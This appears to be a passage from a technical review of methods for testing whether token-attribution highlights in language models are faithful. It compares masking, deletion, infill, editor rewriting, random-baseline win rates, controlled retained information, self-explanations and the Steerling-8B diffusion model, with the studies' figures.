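This measure is high when the model assigns low probability to the words given what came before. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed it for 200 original texts and set the limit at the 99th percentile, so about 1% of unaltered texts would exceed it. They then altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in each text, starting with those that a scoring method ranked highest, and counted every altered text above the limit as out-of-distribution.

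The table shows the results for SST-2, the film-review sentences, averaged over the five replacement levels. The gradient norm here is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

| What replaces the top-ranked tokens | Gradient norm: fine-tuned / instruction-tuned | SHAP: fine-tuned / instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mask symbol | 0.0% / 94.8% | 0.0% / 98.5% |
| Unknown-word symbol | 0.6% / 97.5% | 1.3% / 99.8% |
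| Blocked attention | 0.1% / 80.9% | 0.0% / 74.1% |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.3% / 19.9% | 0.6% / 81.4% |
| Words written by a second model | 1.1% / 1.4% | 0.7% / 1.7% |

For the instruction-tuned model, nearly every masked text is out-of-distribution by this test. Deletion appears to do much less damage when words are selected by the gradient norm than by SHAP, so the damage also depends on which words are selected.

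The high figure for the mask symbol is partly due to how the NLL is calculated. If the model gives the symbol a probability of one in a million, each occurrence adds 13.8 to the NLL, regardless of the rest of the text. But blocked attention inserts no symbol and still puts about 80% of the texts above the limit, so the missing information must also make the remaining words harder to predict. Neither figure is direct evidence that the model's classification of the review becomes erratic.

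The zeros for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model resilient to altered inputs. But they also cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, which the test needs. A model that has learnt to output only "positive" or "negative" may no longer give sensible probabilities even to ordinary sentences, and the limit would then be so high that hardly any text exceeds it. A rate of 0.0%, below the 1% expected for unaltered text, fits this explanation at least as well as it fits resilience.

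Their second piece of evidence does not depend on likelihoods. For each text, they ranked the scoring methods by how many tokens had to be replaced before the predicted label changed. With the fine-tuned model, the rankings were similar for all seven ways of replacing words, but with the instruction-tuned model, they were similar only for the three that used rewriting models. So the choice of replacement does seem to matter less after fine-tuning, at least for comparing scoring methods.

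### Rewriting the highlighted words

The last row of the table shows their remedy, a second model called the editor, which they fine-tuned to fill gaps in a way that fits a given label. Each training example consisted of a text with 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, its label, a marker, and the original text. From these examples, the editor could learn what a gap is and how to write a fluent sentence with the stated sentiment.

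To test a highlight, the procedure is as follows:

1. Mask the top 10% of the tokens.
2. Give the editor the masked text and the label that the classifier considered second most likely.
3. Run the classifier on the editor's new text.
4. If the label has not changed, mask another 10% and repeat, up to 50%.

The score is the average share of tokens masked by the time the label changes, counted as 50% for texts whose label never changes. A lower score is better, because a good highlight should show the editor where a change will affect the label. The classifier never receives a mask symbol.

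On SST-2, with the fine-tuned classifier and the smallest editor, the gradient norm scored 33.5%, and the label changed for 67.5% of the texts. Random tokens scored 44.6%, with label changes in 22.5% of the texts, and integrated gradients scored 45.7%, with changes in 18.5%. These figures imply that, where the label changed, it took about 26% of the tokens on average for both the gradient norm and random tokens. The gradient norm's advantage is therefore that it makes a label change possible in more texts, with little or no reduction in the share of tokens needed.

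Integrated gradients probably need a better test, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero vector as the baseline and only five steps between it and the text, where 100 or more are common. For the instruction-tuned classifier, the differences were small. The gradient norm scored 41.4% on SST-2 and random tokens scored 44.8%. On news topics, no method consistently beat random selection.

The result of fluent rewriting depends on what the editor writes, a difficulty it shares with averaging over likely words. Suppose a poor highlight marks the second "is" in "the plot is thin but the acting is superb". The editor can reverse the verdict by changing it to "wasn't", although "is" contributed almost nothing to the original decision. The highlight then scores well because it marks a place where the decision could be overturned. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that an editor might exploit the classifier's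 shortcuts to change the label, and that generating long texts takes a lot of computation.

### Removing a word with the model's own probabilities

A next-word model can also average over the possible words in a gap without any help from a second model. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by

A = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

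The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary that could have stood in that place. The difficulty is to find the right weights, because a next-word model predicts a token only from the text before it, while the words after the gap are also informative. Bayes' rule supplies them:

weight of w ∝ P(w | text before) × P(text after | text before, w)

Suppose only "great" and "awful" can fill the gap in "The film was ___. I want my money back." From the text before the gap, the model gives "great" a probability of 0.30 and "awful" 0.10. It gives the second sentence a probability of 0.001 after "great" and 0.02 after "awful". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.0003 for "great" and 0.002 for "awful", so "awful" gets 87% of the weight, even though "great" was the more likely next word.

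This average contains no mask symbol, and it is exactly what the model's probabilities imply for a prompt with one unknown token. But like other averages, it gives low scores to words that the context makes obvious, such as "awful" here. Computing the exact sum also requires running the model on the prompt once for every token in the vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method with eight models, but on only seven prompts.

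### Comparing each highlight with fifty random ones

If every replacement method has some effect of its own, one can at least check whether a highlight does better than random words under the same method. *ICE*, by Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty, builds a test on this idea. It keeps the top 20% of the tokens, removes the rest, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

NSR = (s(highlight) − s(empty)) / (s(full text) − s(empty))

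where s is the model's score for its prediction, and s(empty) is the score when the prompt contains no text. This is the normalised sufficiency of Carton, Rathore and Tan, with an empty text as the floor. The program then repeats the measurement with 50 random highlights of the same size. The win rate is the share of them that the real highlight beats.

Basu and Chakraborty remove words either by deleting them or by retrieval infill, which replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that suggest a label. In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty text scores 0.50. Deleting everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the NSR is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. With infill, the model receives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, and the NSR is 0.39. The win rates are the 92% and 68% mentioned earlier.

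The paper labels these results "faithful" and "weakly faithful", but on its own scale any win rate above 60% is faithful, so both get the same verdict. The example also shows how little such a test can establish on a very short text. Five words have only ten possible pairs, one of which is the highlight itself. About five of the 50 random draws should pick that pair, and under deletion a tie counts as a loss, so a win rate of 92% is about as high as one can expect. Even then, the p-value is 0.098. Basu and Chakraborty calculate it by adding one to the number of random highlights that do at least as well and dividing the sum by 51, which here gives 5/51.

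The main experiments covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, two Llama models, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and LFM2. The four tasks used sentences from film reviews, long film reviews (IMDB), news texts labelled by topic, and e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with words highlighted by people. Each combination of model and task used 500 texts and two kinds of highlight, one from attention and one from gradients.

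Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, changing the replacement method moved the win rate of the attention highlights across this threshold.

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
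| DeepSeek, film-review sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-2, film-review sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |

The 44-point gap in the first row is exceptional. The next largest is 23 points, and the paper reports a median gap of only 1.7 points on the three tasks with short texts. The last three changes are between six and eight points, and the paper's margins of error for some other settings are between about two and six points each way. Both methods therefore led to the same conclusion about most attention highlights.

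But in the exceptional case, Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, a developer who tested only with deletion would wrongly conclude that attention and gradients were about equally good. Gradient highlights had a win rate of 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with infill, while attention highlights did worse than chance with infill.

The direction of the gap also varies. Deletion gave higher win rates in two thirds of the comparisons on short texts, while infill gave higher ones for four of the seven models on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty think infill did better on long reviews because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a severely damaged text. Infilled texts can contain phrases a reviewer would be unlikely to write, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", although Basu and Chakraborty describe infill as an in-distribution alternative. Applying the likelihood test from the Gemma experiments to the infilled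 texts would show how unusual they are.

### Highlights that lose to random words

With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 settings (seven models, four tasks and two kinds of highlight). Fourteen of the 18 involved gradient highlights. In one review sentence containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", Llama 3.1's gradient highlight was the word "a", and it lost to every random highlight. ERASER's original scores don't compare highlights with random ones, so a reader could not tell from them when random words do better.

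However, half of these 18 settings had win rates between 45% and 50%, which is weak evidence that a method is worse than chance. Ties also count as losses, so a random highlight's expected win rate is slightly below 50% on very short texts. The clearer failures include GPT-2's gradient highlights on sentence pairs, which won 29.5% of their comparisons.

With GPT-2, unlike with a BERT classifier, the result also depends on the wording of the prompt. Across five phrasings of the request to classify film-review sentences, the win rate of GPT-2's attention highlights ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%, and the model's accuracy ranged from 52% to 74%. An accuracy of 52% is barely better than guessing between two balanced classes, so a highlight may have little to explain.

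For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty found correlations between −0.02 and 0.03 between a highlight's win rate on sentence pairs and its overlap with the human highlights. With about 400 texts per model, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it rules out a strong connection on this task but not a weak one.

### Mask symbols in the same test

Basu and Chakraborty left masking out of their main experiments because they found that it produces degenerate outputs in next-word models. They tested this with GPT-2 on 100 film-review sentences. Attention highlights beat random ones 59.8% of the time when words were deleted, but only 12.9% when words were replaced with the unknown-word symbol and 13.4% when they were replaced with padding. If these symbols merely made the output random, real and random highlights would each win about half the time. A rate of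 13% suggests that the symbols distort the output systematically, and that this affects highlighted words more than random ones.

The paper says that it also tried masking on encoder models, such as BERT, but the results it refers to are for GPT-2. It does not name the replacement method used in a separate experiment on BERT. That experiment compared highlights from four methods (LIME, integrated gradients, attention and gradients) with 100 random highlights per text, on five datasets. Highlights were significantly better than random for some texts in only three of the 20 combinations of method and dataset: gradients and attention on long film reviews (57.4% and 33.2% of the texts) and LIME on short film reviews (11.4%).

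The many zeros look worse than they are, because the paper's test cannot report a share between 0% and 10%. With 100 random highlights, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. To correct for testing many texts at once, the paper uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method with a limit of 0.10, which accepts k of 500 results only if the k smallest p-values are all at most 0.10 × k / 500. Even if all k highlights beat all the random highlights they were compared with, k has to be at least 50. A method that found excellent highlights for 40 of the 500 texts would therefore be listed at 0%.

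### Keeping the same amount of text

A fair comparison between methods also requires each test to remove the same amount of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Xin Huang and Antoni Chan, shows that soft removal does not meet this requirement. In the version for next-word models, each token keeps its embedding with a probability equal to its importance score, and otherwise gets a zero vector. The sufficiency score measures how close the model's next-word probabilities stay to those for the full text. Uniformly high importance scores keep more embeddings, so they tend to improve the result, as in the original version.

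With Llama 3.1 on long film reviews, the effect was large enough to give random scores a high soft sufficiency of 0.132 (here higher is better). They kept 80 words on average. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089. Of the eight sets of scores compared, only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random. It kept 62 words and scored 0.138.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

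(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 0.81, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The first keeps 0.9 tokens on average and the second 1.4. For a target of π = 0.35, α is 0.5 for the first method and 1 for the second, and the two sets of scores become identical. That is reasonable, because both methods rank the tokens in the same way and differ only in scale. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

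After the correction, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency, for both Llama and Mistral. The results were much worse on comprehensiveness. For film-review sentences, random scores beat seven of the eight methods with one model and all eight with the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above 0.5, meaning that the test kept, or removed, more than half of the text's importance. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need more context to do the task at all or whether the methods misorder the top tokens. The second possibility would be a serious problem for anyone who highlights only a few words, because those words are the top tokens.

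Zero vectors might also contribute because they are unfamiliar inputs, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may differ from natural text. They offer a variant that freezes the network's attention at the values it had for the full text. A missing word then cannot change how the network distributes its attention over the other words, so the test measures only the effect of the word's content.

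The bias affects other comparisons too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that combines attention, the curvature of the output and the effect of masking each token, and evaluates its faithfulness with the uncorrected soft scores. The method's lead over others may therefore come partly from how much text its scores keep. Its formula also doesn't specify what replaces a masked token, referring only to "a chosen scheme".

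### Asking a chat model for its own highlight

One can ask a chat model which words were important to its classification. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy test such answers in *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?* (2024). They have a model classify a text and list the most important words, then replace those words with [REDACTED] and have the model classify the text again. If the words were as important as the model's answer indicated, the classification should change. According to *ICE*, they found that faithfulness depends on the type of explanation, the model and the task.

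The test needs no access to the network's internal numbers, so it also works for models available only as an online service. The second classification needs a separate conversation, since the model could otherwise look up the missing words. Unlike a mask symbol, "[REDACTED]" is ordinary text that occurs in real documents, and the prompt can explain what it means. It may still carry unwanted associations, for example with official secrets. A likelihood test would show how unusual the altered reviews are for a particular model.

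A model can pass this test without any insight into its own decision. When asked about the film review, it might name "superb" because any reader would, and removing "superb" would change the verdict of almost any competent classifier. Passing shows that the named words matter to the output, but not that the model found them by inspecting how it had decided. Redacting the same number of random words would be a useful comparison here too, because heavy redaction might change the verdict whichever words are missing.

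Basu and Chakraborty tried a similar test on the reasoning that models write before they answer, removing sentences instead of words. On film-review sentences, two unnamed models were both 97% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how far the answer depends on the written reasoning, one scored 0.87 and the other 0.00. They call the second model's reasoning "decorative". But a capable model can classify a short review directly, so its answer may stay the same when sentences are removed because it works out the answer again each time.

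### A generative model trained with blanks

Another approach is to build a generative model that is trained on inputs containing the mask symbol. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Diffusion language models write by filling in blanks. Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 mask symbols, makes a prediction for each, keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, and repeats until no masks remain.

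Its training reverses the same process. As in masked fine-tuning, tokens are masked at a random rate between 0% and 100%, but each block gets a new rate and the model is trained to restore the original tokens. Andreas Madsen is an author of both papers, and the newer one describes its method as an extension of masked fine-tuning to pretraining. When Guide Labs later trained the model to follow instructions, it masked the user's messages as well as the model's replies, so that a prompt with masked tokens would still resemble its training data.

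The paper states agreement, one of its two conditions for faithfulness, as an inequality. Let Δℓ be the real change in the model's raw score for an output when someone alters the input, and let Δℓ̂ be the change that the explanation predicts. Agreement requires

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

for a stated tolerance ξ. Replacing a word with [MASK] clearly meets the other condition, validity, in Steerling-8B, and would not in an ordinary next-word model.

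Steerling-8B computes importance scores using integrated gradients, with the embedding of [MASK] as the baseline. Training includes the two ends of the path from the baseline to the real word, but not the points between them, which are blends of the word and [MASK]. The paper incorrectly states that the path consists of states the model was trained on.

It is also doubtful that these scores agree with the effects of masking. In the earlier example, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking both "great" and "liked" lowered the confidence by 0.45, while masking either one alone lowered it by 0.02 or 0.03. If integrated gradients divide the 0.45 about equally, each word gets a score of roughly 0.22, far more than the effect of masking it alone. Leave-one-out scores would match the effects of masking each word alone, but they would add up to only 0.05 for the pair.

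The paper illustrates its token scores on a single output. Its four interpretability measures, tracked during training, all concern a different kind of explanation, which divides each raw output score exactly into contributions from "concepts" such as topics and tones. These contributions agree with the output by design, because the network adds them up to produce it. The token scores have no comparable guarantee. Planting known shortcuts or comparing the token scores with random highlights would test them directly.

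Steerling-8B also shares a limitation of masked fine-tuning, since its training hides words at random rather than by importance. Guide Labs acknowledges that two training runs would still produce different networks. The networks would share a baseline and scoring method but could highlight different words in the same review.

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven general benchmarks before instruction tuning. Six older open models of similar size average between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. All six took between two and sixteen times as much computation to train, so interpretability alone does not explain the gap. After instruction tuning, on a partly different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 33.6%, while LLaDA, another diffusion model with eight billion parameters, averages 54.7%.
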